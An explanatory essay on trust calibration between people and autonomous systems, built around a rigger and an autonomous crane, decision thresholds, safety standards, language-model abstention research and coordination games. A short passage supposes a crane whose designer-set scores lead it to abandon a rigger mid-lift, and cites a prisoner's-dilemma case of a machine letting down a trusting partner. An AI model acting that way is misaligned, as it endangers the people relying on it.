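# Trust between humans and autonomous systems: how much confidence is needed before acting on another party's choice

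## The problem and its terms

Trust between humans and autonomous systems is a subject in human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. The practical question is how much confidence a person and a machine sharing a task each need in the other's choice before acting on it. This question comes up on flight decks, on ships' bridges and in factory control rooms, but a small invented case shows its structure more clearly.

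A rigger and an autonomous crane have to lift a load that stands in a frame, held upright by one last restraint. The rigger must release the restraint at the same moment the crane takes the weight, and neither can see the other's choice until both have moved. Each party can *commit*, which means doing its part, or *hold*, which is the safe option. If both commit, the lift succeeds and each gains G = 1. A party that commits alone loses L, because the load may topple on a rigger who releases it too soon, and a crane that pulls against a fastened load may wreck its cable. A party that holds gets 0, whatever the other does. The crane's payoffs are scores that its designers gave to the outcomes.

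### Why a good average does not settle the move

Suppose the crane has completed 95 of every 100 lifts it started. Whether the rigger should commit still depends on L, the loss if the crane fails, relative to a gain of 1 if it succeeds. At that success rate, committing gains 0.90 on average if L is 1 but loses 1.55 if L is 50, so the rigger should commit in the first case and not in the second.

The average success rate can also differ from the rate in the case at hand. Suppose nine lifts in ten take place in still air, where the crane succeeds 99% of the time, and the rest in gusts, where it succeeds 59% of the time. The overall rate is still 95%, so a rigger who relies on it in a gust overestimates the crane's chance of success by 36 percentage points. In *Trust in automation*, a review on which much later work builds, Lee and See (2004) name ways in which a person's trust can fail to reflect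 such differences. Trust has poor *resolution* when large changes in a machine's capability produce only small changes in trust. It has low *functional specificity* when it is based on the whole system rather than the particular function or mode in use, and low *temporal specificity* when it reflects long-term changes in the machine's capability but not moment-to-moment ones.

The crane's record is also limited because it counts only lifts that the crane started. It shows how well the crane lifts once it has committed, but little about whether it will commit now, with this rigger. Better statistics on completed lifts would not solve this problem. If the crane's software rates the rigger as unlikely to release in time, the crane will hold, and a rigger who relied on its record will have committed alone. The crane has the same problem in predicting what the rigger will do, since a rigger with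 an excellent history may be ten hours into a shift or have doubts about the crane.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

"Trust" and "reliance" are nearly interchangeable in ordinary speech, and this causes much confusion in the research. The definitions below distinguish them.

- *Trust* is one party's belief about how likely another is to do its part correctly in a given situation. The rigger puts the chance that the crane will take this load at 90%.
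- *Reliance* is acting on another party's choice. The rigger releases the restraint.
- *Reliability* is the actual probability that a party does its part correctly in a given situation. In this wind the crane would manage about 80 lifts in 100.
- *Trust calibration* is the match between trust and reliability, case by case as well as on average. The rigger expects 99% in still air and 59% in gusts, and the crane performs accordingly.
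- *Over-trust* is trust above what the other party's reliability warrants, such as the rigger's 90% for a crane that manages 80%.
- *Under-trust* is trust below what that reliability warrants. The crane's software gives 70% to a rigger who releases on time in 95 cases out of 100.

The crane's "beliefs" are just estimates that its software computes, and the problem does not depend on whether a machine can believe things in any richer sense.

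Lee and See report that the most widely used definition of trust is a different one, from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, who define it as a *willingness* to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Some writers even equate trust with the risky behaviour itself. Lee and See object that this confuses trust with everything else that affects behaviour, such as workload or operators' confidence in their own skill. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller completely but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. They therefore set out a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour, and they class trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour.

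People can also sensibly rely on a machine they do not think much of. The National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022), a chapter of a report on teams of people and AI systems, points out that it can be right to give a task to an AI system that does it worse than a person would, if this frees the person for something more important. So an observer who sees the rigger release the restraint cannot tell from that what the rigger believes about the crane. An attitude in Lee and See's sense includes both a belief and a feeling about it. The narrower sense, belief alone, is more convenient for the lift because the rigger can weigh a probability against L.

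### Misuse and disuse

Over-trust and under-trust are faults of belief. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supply the usual terms for the faults of behaviour that often follow. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which can appear as poor monitoring or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing automation. Lee and See give examples of both. Pilots who trusted an Airbus A320's autopilot did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In an example of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

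Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which arise when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault is present in one check out of 1,000, and an alarm always detects it but also sounds in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. Over 1,000 checks the alarm sounds about eleven times, and ten of those are false. An operator who starts to ignore it is responding to real experience, so disuse is not always the user's fault. Parasuraman and Riley call it *abuse* when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for how this affects the people who must work with the result, and they think abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse.

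A bad outcome does not prove misuse. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (2003), a literature review for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, reports an argument by the psychologist Neville Moray that it is rational to check a highly reliable system less often, and that even the best possible schedule of checks will miss some faults. If a crane drops a load, whether the rigger over-trusted it depends on how reliable the crane was before the lift, and a single dropped load is only weak evidence of that.

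### Three things a party may not know

Game theorists say a party has *incomplete information* when it does not know another's abilities, aims, payoffs or beliefs. For the rigger, the unknowns are whether the crane is capable, whether it is working towards the same outcome, and what its software estimates about the rigger. These are worth keeping separate because evidence that settles one may have no bearing on the others.

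Ability is the most familiar basis for trust. For a crane, it means whether the motors, sensors and software can handle a given load in a given wind. The obvious evidence is past lifts, a kind of information Lee and See call *performance*. They add *process*, meaning how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Process matters most when there is no record of similar conditions. A rigger who knows how the crane compensates for sway can make a reasonable guess about a wind in which it has never lifted.

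A crane that lifts well may still have different aims from the rigger's. Suppose its designers score it on the output of the whole building site, and leaving for an urgent job across the yard scores 2, whatever the rigger does. Staying to commit would score 1 if the rigger commits and minus L if the rigger holds, so leaving is better in either case, however skilled the crane is at lifting. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, describes a worse case, the prisoner's dilemma, in which a party gains most by letting down a partner who trusted it. He hopes that designers can keep future machines out of such situations. The National Academies observe that most research on trust in teams and automation assumes a shared goal, and think that this assumption needs checking each time. They worry less about hostile machines than about a system that acts on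 a wider range of information than its human partner has, so that the aims of the two diverge even though the system performs well. Lee and See call the relevant information *purpose*, the use that the designers intended, and it helps operators only if somebody has told them about it.

Confidence in a partner also depends on what the partner believes about you. A crane may be perfectly able to lift a load and gain only from a successful lift, but if its software puts the rigger's chance of releasing at 40%, it may well hold. If the rigger suspects this, the rigger will hold too. Each then gets 0 instead of 1, although both are competent and would gain from the lift. More evidence of the crane's lifting skill would not help. The rigger needs to know something about the software's estimate of the rigger, which may in turn depend on how the software expects the rigger to judge the crane.

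Performance, process and purpose all describe the party that someone is deciding whether to trust, but they don't cover what that party believes about the person deciding. This is probably because the automation Lee and See had in mind mostly did not decide whether to rely on its operator.

### Trust in both directions

Some joint work has always needed trust on both sides. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* quotes the air traffic specialist V. David Hopkin, who noted that pilots have to trust controllers to issue safe instructions and controllers have to trust pilots to carry them out. Replacing either person with a machine does not remove this dependence. When a crane takes the weight because a sensor or a hand signal indicates that the restraint is off, it is acting on a human choice, and the result is a loss L if the signal was mistaken.

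Sheridan goes further and proposes that automation should keep a model of each user that estimates what the user is likely to do in given circumstances and is updated with experience. The machine could then adapt, for instance by suggesting an easier control mode or disabling controls that the user tends to get wrong. He treats the result as a two-player game with a table of payoffs. He makes clear that this is a concept paper without data, so it supports the claim that reciprocal trust can be modelled, but not that modelling it makes joint work safer.

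### Where the ideas come from

Research on trust in machines began by borrowing from research on trust in people. In the 1970s, the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might govern people's dealings with automation as it governs their dealings with one another. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* dates the empirical work to Moray's group at Toronto, especially Bonnie Muir's doctoral studies in the 1980s. Muir took a model of trust in close relationships, with predictability, dependability and faith as its components, and applied it to operators supervising simulated industrial plant. She found that by trusting a machine, operators mostly meant expecting it to do its job competently. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, credit her 1987 paper with the idea of calibrated trust, in which a user's trust exactly matches what the system can do. Parasuraman and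 Riley then supplied the terms misuse and disuse in 1997, and Lee and See made *appropriate* reliance the aim of design. This aim differs considerably from simply increasing trust, since a designer who only wants operators to trust a machine more will be content with over-trust.

Game theorists studied the problem separately. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) examined how people coordinate when each one's best move depends on the other's, and John Harsanyi showed in 1967 and 1968 how to analyse games whose players do not know one another's payoffs or beliefs. The lift closely resembles a standard example, the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can settle for a hare alone. The two lines of work have since become more closely connected, and the National Academies recommend that trust researchers describe their experiments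 by "situation structures", two-by-two tables of each party's choices and the outcomes.

Such tables help explain why better calibration has not reliably improved joint performance. If a person and a machine tend to fail on the same cases, knowing when to distrust the machine helps little, because the person's own judgement would have been wrong too. This matters less for the rigger, whose alternative to relying on the crane is to leave the load in place, not to lift it by hand.

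Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They accept that trust calibration is useful for what they call small-world problems, where the options, the possible states of the world and the consequences are all known, but argue that researchers have stretched it to problems where these are not known. In their example, a hiker in a gathering storm asks an AI tool which of two paths is shorter. The tool answers correctly, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the answer but wrong to ask only about path length. The lift is set up as a small-world problem, since the rigger and the crane have two moves each and the payoffs are fixed, and the rigger could discover most of what they do not know about the crane. On a real site, someone would also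 have to ask whether to lift the load at all that day, and calibrated trust in the crane does not answer that question.

Within those limits, the rigger first works out how much confidence the stakes require, then allows for the fact that the crane is also deciding. The next questions concern evidence: how long a track record has to be, how far to believe the confidence a machine reports, what leads people to trust too much or too little, and how the crane should judge the rigger. If the evidence falls short, the parties need a better way to proceed than guessing. Measuring and correcting trust comes after that, along with the record of joint tasks that went wrong.

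## Working out the confidence an action requires

Holding pays the rigger 0, while committing gains G or loses L, depending on the crane. If the rigger puts the probability that the crane will do its part at p, then committing is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, so it beats holding when

pG > (1 − p)L.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(L + G) > L, and dividing by L + G gives

p > L / (L + G).

The right-hand side is the *required confidence*, the lowest probability that the crane will do its part at which acting on its choice is worth the risk. At exactly that value the rigger has no reason to prefer either move. With G = 1, the rule gives these figures:

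| Loss L if the crane fails | Required confidence | Failures the rigger can accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 in 10 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 |

Only the ratio of L to G matters, so the rigger does not have to put a price on a toppled load, only judge how many successful lifts would make up for one failure. A crane that succeeds 95% of the time succeeds 19 times for each failure, so it is worth relying on if L is below 19. The same crane was therefore worth relying on at L = 1 but not at L = 50, where the required confidence is 0.98.

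Small errors in p also matter more as L grows. Suppose the rigger's p is too high by a tenth of a percentage point. At L = 1, this overstates the expected value of committing by 0.002. At L = 999, it overstates it by 1, which is as much as the lift could gain.

### When holding has a value or a cost

So far holding has paid nothing. Often there is a fallback, such as waiting for a second crane, and it has some value v. Committing must now beat v instead of 0, and the required confidence becomes

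(L + v) / (L + G).

With L = 9 and v = 0.5, the required confidence is 9.5/10, or 0.95, compared with 0.9 without the fallback. The better the fallback, the surer the rigger should be before giving it up. If v is as large as G, no level of confidence is enough.

The value of holding can also be negative. Suppose a storm is coming, and a load left in its frame overnight will do damage worth 4. Then v = −4, and with L = 9 the required confidence falls to 5/10. If the load would do damage worth 9 or more, the threshold is zero and the rigger should commit even if the crane will probably fail.

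*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule in a form that makes this easier to see. The threshold is the penalty for acting wrongly divided by the sum of that penalty and the penalty for wrongly holding back. In the storm, committing to a crane that fails is 5 worse than holding (a loss of 9 instead of 4), and holding when the crane would have succeeded is also 5 worse than committing (a loss of 4 instead of a gain of 1), so the threshold is one half. In one of the paper's examples, a college can offer a struggling student extra support. The penalty is 100 for giving unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to step in before the student drops out. The threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9%, so the college should often offer support even when the student would probably stay without it.

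So nobody can tell which move is the cautious one without looking at the downsides of both. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how the public and its institutions assess risks, makes a similar point about risk management in general, that doing nothing is an option that needs the same rough estimates as any other.

### The rule in sociology, pattern recognition and medicine

Writers in several fields arrived at this rule separately. The sociologist James Coleman, in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), treated trusting someone as a bet worth making when p/(1 − p) exceeds L/G, where p is the chance that the other person proves trustworthy. This is the rigger's inequality written as odds. It implies that a person can reasonably trust someone who will probably let them down, if there is little to lose and much to gain.

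In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow studied machines that read printed characters and can either name a character or reject it and leave it to a person. He assigned separate losses to an error, a rejection and a correct reading. The machine should name the character only if its probability of being right is at least (error loss − rejection loss)/(error loss − correct-reading loss). If the losses are L for an error, −v for a rejection and −G for a correct reading, this threshold is (L + v)/(L + G), which is the rule with a fallback.

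In medicine, waiting to act can be dangerous. In 1980 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described a treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat without further investigation. In its simplest form, it equals the harm of treating a healthy patient divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating a sick one. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat at a 10% chance of disease. Pauker and Kassirer also considered tests that carry some risk. In that case there are two thresholds, and testing is the best choice only between them. Outside that range, the result is too unlikely to change the decision to justify the risk. A rigger deciding whether to check a crane before a lift can reason in the same way.

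### Confidence targets for language models

A language model asked a question also has two moves, to answer or to say that it does not know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models state falsehoods confidently partly because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the terms of the lift, G is 1 and L is 0, so the required confidence is zero and guessing is always the better move. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined used this kind of scoring.

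In the remedy Kalai and colleagues propose, the tester first chooses a required confidence t and then sets the penalty L that makes t the right threshold. With G = 1, solving t = L/(L + 1) for L gives a penalty of t/(1 − t), which is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (For t = 0.75, the preprint lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) The instructions give the model the required confidence. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, but they think this is impractical because the harm varies with the application and the users.

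Even a small penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article on the same work, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, almost never abstained and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone, but any penalty above about 0.04 points per error puts the newer one ahead. With a penalty of 1, both would score below zero and would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Applying these penalties afterward is a little unfair, since neither model was answering under them.

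Stating a target does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier attempt to train a model on randomly varied targets and confirmed the earlier finding that the model abstained equally often whatever the target. The paper attributes this to how training scales the scores. The usual method samples several answers to each question, compares each answer's score with the group's average, and divides by the spread of scores in the group. When a group contains only two kinds of outcome, such as right and wrong answers, this division cancels the size of the penalty. A penalty of 9 for a mistake then has the same effect on training as a penalty of 1.

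He and colleagues removed the division. To stop the largest penalties from dominating the training, they also gradually scaled down all the scores at high targets, which leaves the decision rule unchanged because G and L shrink together. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their smaller model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points short of the highest target. There was no shortfall on school-level arithmetic problems, but on a set of obscure factual questions, where the model was right less than 5% of the time if forced to answer, accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the target. The model had learned to abstain more when the stakes were higher, but it could not distinguish well enough between the questions it would answer correctly and those it would get wrong.

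Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate checker to decide which of its answers to release. Their scoring gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, which is the same rule with both payoffs scaled down. Compared with a filter based on the model's own confidence, the checker raised the share of questions answered on one trivia set from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set, it also beat the filter but scored lower than never answering. Never answering scores zero, as holding does for the rigger, so any method that scores below zero is committing too often.

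A model with no stated threshold still behaves as if it had one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, given no instruction about a threshold, abstained half the time when its confidence was 77%. By the rule, a system would act this way if a wrong answer lost about 3.3 times as much as a right one gained. A crane controller with no stated L would also have some threshold, which might not suit the people standing near the load.

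### Whether models act on their own beliefs

Following the rule takes two steps: forming a belief, then weighing the possible losses to decide whether to act on it. The final decision alone doesn't show which step went wrong, so Yamin and colleagues designed their study to separate the two.

The researchers took 20 public datasets from fields such as finance, medicine and equipment failure, and turned ten records from each into short prose descriptions. For each of the 200 cases, a model first estimated the probability of some event, such as a student dropping out, from a prompt that mentioned no decision. The researchers averaged five such estimates. In a fresh conversation, the model then received the same description with a choice between acting and holding, and gave both a probability and a decision. The costs came in five combinations, with thresholds from 0.091 to 0.909, and in eight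 wordings, including ones about insurance, betting and trading. The prompts never stated the threshold. The researchers ran each prompt twice, which produced 16,000 decisions for each way of prompting a model.

The six models were small, with up to 12 billion parameters, and came from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. When they had to answer directly, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it gave in the same reply. Larger models did hardly better. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the error rate to between 5% and 8% for three of the models, but the others were still wrong in 15% to 50% of cases, even with a worked example. Under direct prompting, the probabilities also shifted by 0.16 to 0.24 when stakes were introduced, after allowing for random variation, although the evidence had not changed. This is a serious fault because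 L then enters the calculation twice.

The researchers next trained the models on examples that paired each model's own original belief with the action that the rule implies. Three models that reasoned step by step then misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar wordings. The skill carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of describing the costs. When training left out a whole family of wordings, models that answered directly still made errors in 16% to 43% of cases. This suggests that they had partly learned to recognise particular kinds of problem rather than to apply the rule.

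Another part of the study replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text of the same length. Without both costs there is no threshold, so the right response is to give the probability, name what is missing and make no decision. When prompted directly, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and to at least 93% for the other five models. The best arrangement used two models in sequence, the first to check that both costs were present and the second to decide. For the rigger and the crane, declining to decide has the same result as holding, so a missing cost needs attention before the lift begins.

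Yamin and colleagues measured whether decisions fit beliefs, not whether the beliefs were accurate, so a model could pass their test while being wrong about every student. They deliberately chose small models, for uses where data cannot leave the premises or a reply must come quickly. They cite earlier work that found the largest models fairly coherent, though imperfect. A crane's onboard controller would probably be closer to the small models in this respect.

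### How engineers grade severity

Safety engineers rarely calculate L/(L + G) for a single decision. They sort failures into classes by severity and fix a tolerable probability for each class in advance. For large passenger aircraft, the European and American certification authorities use these classes:

| Class | Typical effect of the failure | Highest acceptable average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
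| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some extra work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure came from accident records. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused roughly a tenth of them, which gave a target of one per 10 million flight hours for all systems together. The authorities then assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target among them.

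Each class allows one hundredth of the failure rate of the class before it. Under the rigger's rule, the acceptable failure rate is close to G/L when L is large, so a loss 100 times worse reduces the acceptable rate to about one hundredth. By that rule, the table's limits imply that a catastrophic failure is about a million times as bad as a minor one.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, covers devices such as a cut-out that stops a crane when the load is too heavy. It defines four *safety integrity levels*. For a device that has to act no more than about once a year, the level limits the chance that it fails when needed:

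| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

For devices that work continuously, the limits are rates per hour, down to between one in a billion and one in 100 million for level 4. Designers using a method described in the standard set the level by considering not only severity but also how often people are exposed to the danger, whether they could get out of the way, and how often the danger would arise without the device.

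Neither scheme takes account of the possible gain, G. Under the rigger's rule, a sufficiently valuable lift justifies a less reliable crane, but an airline cannot get a lower standard for a route on the grounds that the route is profitable. There is good reason to leave G out, because the rigger's rule weighs one party's possible gain against its own possible loss, whereas passengers and bystanders bear much of the loss when a machine fails and may get little of the gain. On a building site where a dropped load could hit someone else, a fixed limit on failures may be fairer than a threshold that the rigger works out alone.

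### When the loss is catastrophic

As the possible loss grows relative to the gain, the required confidence approaches 1 without reaching it. If a failed lift would bring the crane down on an occupied building, with a loss a million times the gain, the rigger needs a confidence of about 0.999999. It would take millions of successful lifts to support that figure from experience, so in practice it has to come from a calculation, which may be wrong.

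Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out what follows from this. A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion really gives the chance of disaster *if its argument is sound*. Writing X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The chance of both is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the disaster happened, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion event.

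Suppose the crane's maker calculates that one lift in a million will fail. The rigger sees a 1% chance that the calculation left out something important, such as a fault in a software update, and thinks one lift in ten would fail in that case. The overall chance of failure is then about one in 1,000. The rigger's confidence is just under 0.999, which is not enough when L is 999 or more. Lowering the calculated figure to one in a billion would hardly change the overall chance, because nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong.

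It is hard to measure how often arguments of this kind are flawed, but Ord and colleagues collect some evidence that a rate of one in a thousand is optimistic. One analysis estimated that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital studies suggest that staff get the dose wrong for 1% to 2% of the drugs they give, even though lives depend on it. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

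The main example is the risk that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. An influential study of an American collider put one such risk below two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to estimate. The study did contain a flaw, because it took the survival of the Earth and the stars as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that nobody would be there to observe the alternative. Two researchers noticed this only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was lower still, below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not concealed a large danger, but nobody could have known that beforehand. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017)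 reports that a physicist later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva. Such a small number is almost useless as a measure of the machine's safety, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is so much larger.

IEC 61508 includes a limit of this kind. Its lowest failure rates are one in 100,000 demands and one in a billion hours, and nobody may claim a lower rate for a single safety system, even if their calculation supports one.

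### Replies to the difficulty

Ord and colleagues accept that, for risks of ordinary size, a flawed argument might just as well have overstated the danger as understated it. When the estimate is close to zero, though, nearly any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the probability. Their case is weaker on the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which they admit is the hardest term to estimate. In the crane example, the ceiling of 0.999 depended on a guess that one lift in ten would fail. A guess of one in 1,000 would raise the ceiling to 0.99999, so the reasoning shows that there is a ceiling but gives only a rough idea of its value.

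Some critics fear that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. *Probing the Improbable* answers that where no plausible mechanism exists, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses a related worry, "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands action by describing a vast but extremely unlikely harm. It replies that the probabilities people claim for the risk from advanced AI are far from tiny. This is a fair answer for AI but doesn't help where the probability really is tiny. The rigger has less reason to worry about either problem, because cranes can drop loads in well-known ways, and leaving the load in its frame would not drop it.

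Independent checks can raise the limit on justified confidence. If a second argument for safety does not share the weaknesses of the first, both have to fail before the rigger is left with no estimate. Ord and colleagues credit a 2008 safety study of the Geneva collider with this approach. Its arguments were that any black holes would decay at once; that if they did not, they would keep their electric charge, so similar ones created by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage; and that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues still did not think the study should settle the question. They considered a society that would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from a machine that might kill 6.5 billion people. Even with only one chance in 10,000 of a flaw in the argument, the chance of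 disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had offered reasons to think it was that low.

Another reply is to reduce L, so that the decision no longer depends on a confidence that nobody can justify. Aircraft designers do something similar. Besides the limit of one in a billion, the certification rules require that no single failure can be catastrophic, however improbable.

Suppose L for the lift is 999, and a safety line would reduce it to 9 by catching the load if the crane fails. If the line always holds, the required confidence drops from 0.999 to 0.9. If the line breaks one time in 100, the average loss when the crane fails is 18.9, and the required confidence is just under 0.95. A crane with a 95% success rate, far too low without the line, now just qualifies. The rigger does not need to know the line's reliability very precisely, since doubling its failure rate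 raises the required confidence only to about 0.97. However, these figures assume that the line and the crane fail independently. If a gust that makes the crane fail also snaps the line half the time, the rigger needs a confidence of 0.998, almost as high as without the line.

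## When the other party is also deciding whether to rely on you

So far we have treated the probability that the crane will do its part as fixed, like the failure rate of a motor. But if the crane's software uses the same rule to decide whether to rely on the rigger, the probability that each will do its part depends on the probability that the other will, and knowing the required confidence is no longer enough to determine what either should do.

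### Two stable outcomes

The table shows the payoffs for the lift, with the rigger's first in each cell.

| | Crane commits | Crane holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Rigger commits** | 1, 1 | −L, 0 |
| **Rigger holds** | 0, −L | 0, 0 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of moves from which no party can gain by changing its own move alone. The lift has two stable ones. If both commit, a party that switched to holding would get 0 instead of 1. If both hold, a party that switched to committing would lose L. (There is a third, in which each commits at random with a probability of exactly L/(L + 1), but any slight change in either party's expectations upsets it.)

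The lift is therefore a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma. Neither party gains by letting down a partner who commits, so the only reason to hold back is doubt about the other party. *Let's Dance Together*, an experiment on synchrony and cooperation, used a group version with real money. Each member could take a certain $7 or choose an option that paid $10 if everyone in the group chose it and nothing otherwise. The required confidence that all the others will choose the $10 option is therefore 0.7.

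### Risk dominance and p-dominance

Both parties prefer the outcome in which both commit, but it is the more fragile one when L is large. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten compare the two equilibria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) by multiplying what each party would lose by departing from an equilibrium alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is *risk-dominant*. Departing from "both commit" costs each party G, for a product of G², and departing from "both hold" costs each party L, for a product of L². Holding therefore becomes risk-dominant once L exceeds G, although both would still gain if both committed. With G = 1 and L = 9, the products are 1 for committing and 81 for holding.

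The same dividing line applies if a party has no idea what its partner will do and gives each move a probability of one half. The party should commit if the required confidence is below one half, that is, when L is less than G.

Stephen Morris, Rafael Rob and Hyun Song Shin made this a matter of degree in 1995. A pair of moves is *p-dominant* if each party's move is its best one whenever it believes, with probability at least p, that the other will make its own move in the pair. The lower p is, the more each party can doubt the other and still do best by making its move. At L = 9, "both commit" is 0.9-dominant and "both hold" is 0.1-dominant, so a 10% suspicion that the crane will hold is enough to justify the rigger in holding.

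None of this proves that sensible parties will hold back. Harsanyi and Selten themselves thought that an equilibrium better for everyone should take priority over a risk-dominant one, because rational players would expect each other to see its advantages. Harsanyi later dropped that priority.

The two parties' stakes can differ. Suppose the rigger would lose 9 by committing alone, but the crane's designers score a lone commitment by the crane at only −0.1. The products are then 0.9 for holding and 1 for committing, so "both commit" becomes risk-dominant. The rigger still needs a confidence of 0.9, but the crane now needs only about 0.09. The crane would therefore pull even if it gave the rigger only a 10% chance of releasing the load, and if the load were still fastened, the pull would damage the cable as much as before.

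### Why another acknowledgement need not settle the matter

The parties could address this by telling each other what they plan to do. Neither has a reason to lie, because a party that plans to hold gets 0 whatever the other does. But it is hard for the sender to know that its message has arrived.

Computer scientists know this as the *coordinated attack problem*. Two generals on separate hills will win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes an attack at dawn but will not go without a reply. The second replies but cannot tell whether the reply arrived, and so wants an acknowledgement. No number of messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack. To see why, take the shortest exchange after which both would attack. Whoever sent the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, and so attacks either way.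 The other general must then attack even without receiving it, so a shorter exchange would have been enough. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016) notes that the impossibility holds even if messages are only slightly unreliable.

The generals want a guarantee, whereas the rigger would act with 0.9 confidence. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein used what is now called the *email game* to show that the problem can remain even when the parties accept some risk. In a version adapted to the lift, the load is ready half the time, and only the rigger can see whether it is. When it is ready, the rigger's device sends a message to the crane. The crane's device automatically acknowledges it, the rigger's device acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a one in a hundred chance of being lost. Each party can see how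 many messages its own device has sent. With L = 9, the reasoning is as follows.

1. If the load is not ready, the rigger holds. A crane that has received nothing also holds, since the likeliest explanation by far is that the load is not ready.
2. Now take a rigger who has sent one message and heard nothing back. Either the message was lost, which has a probability of 0.01, or it arrived and the reply was lost, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The first is slightly more likely, and in that case the crane has received nothing and will hold. The chance that the crane commits is therefore below one half, and the rigger holds.
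3. A crane that has sent one acknowledgement and heard nothing more is in the same position. Probably the acknowledgement was lost, and then the rigger is holding for the reason just given. So the crane holds too.

The argument repeats at every step. After a hundred messages, both parties know that the load is ready, know that the other knows it, and so on through many more layers, but both still hold whenever L is at least as large as G. Rubinstein called this result paradoxical because real people who had exchanged so many messages would surely go ahead.

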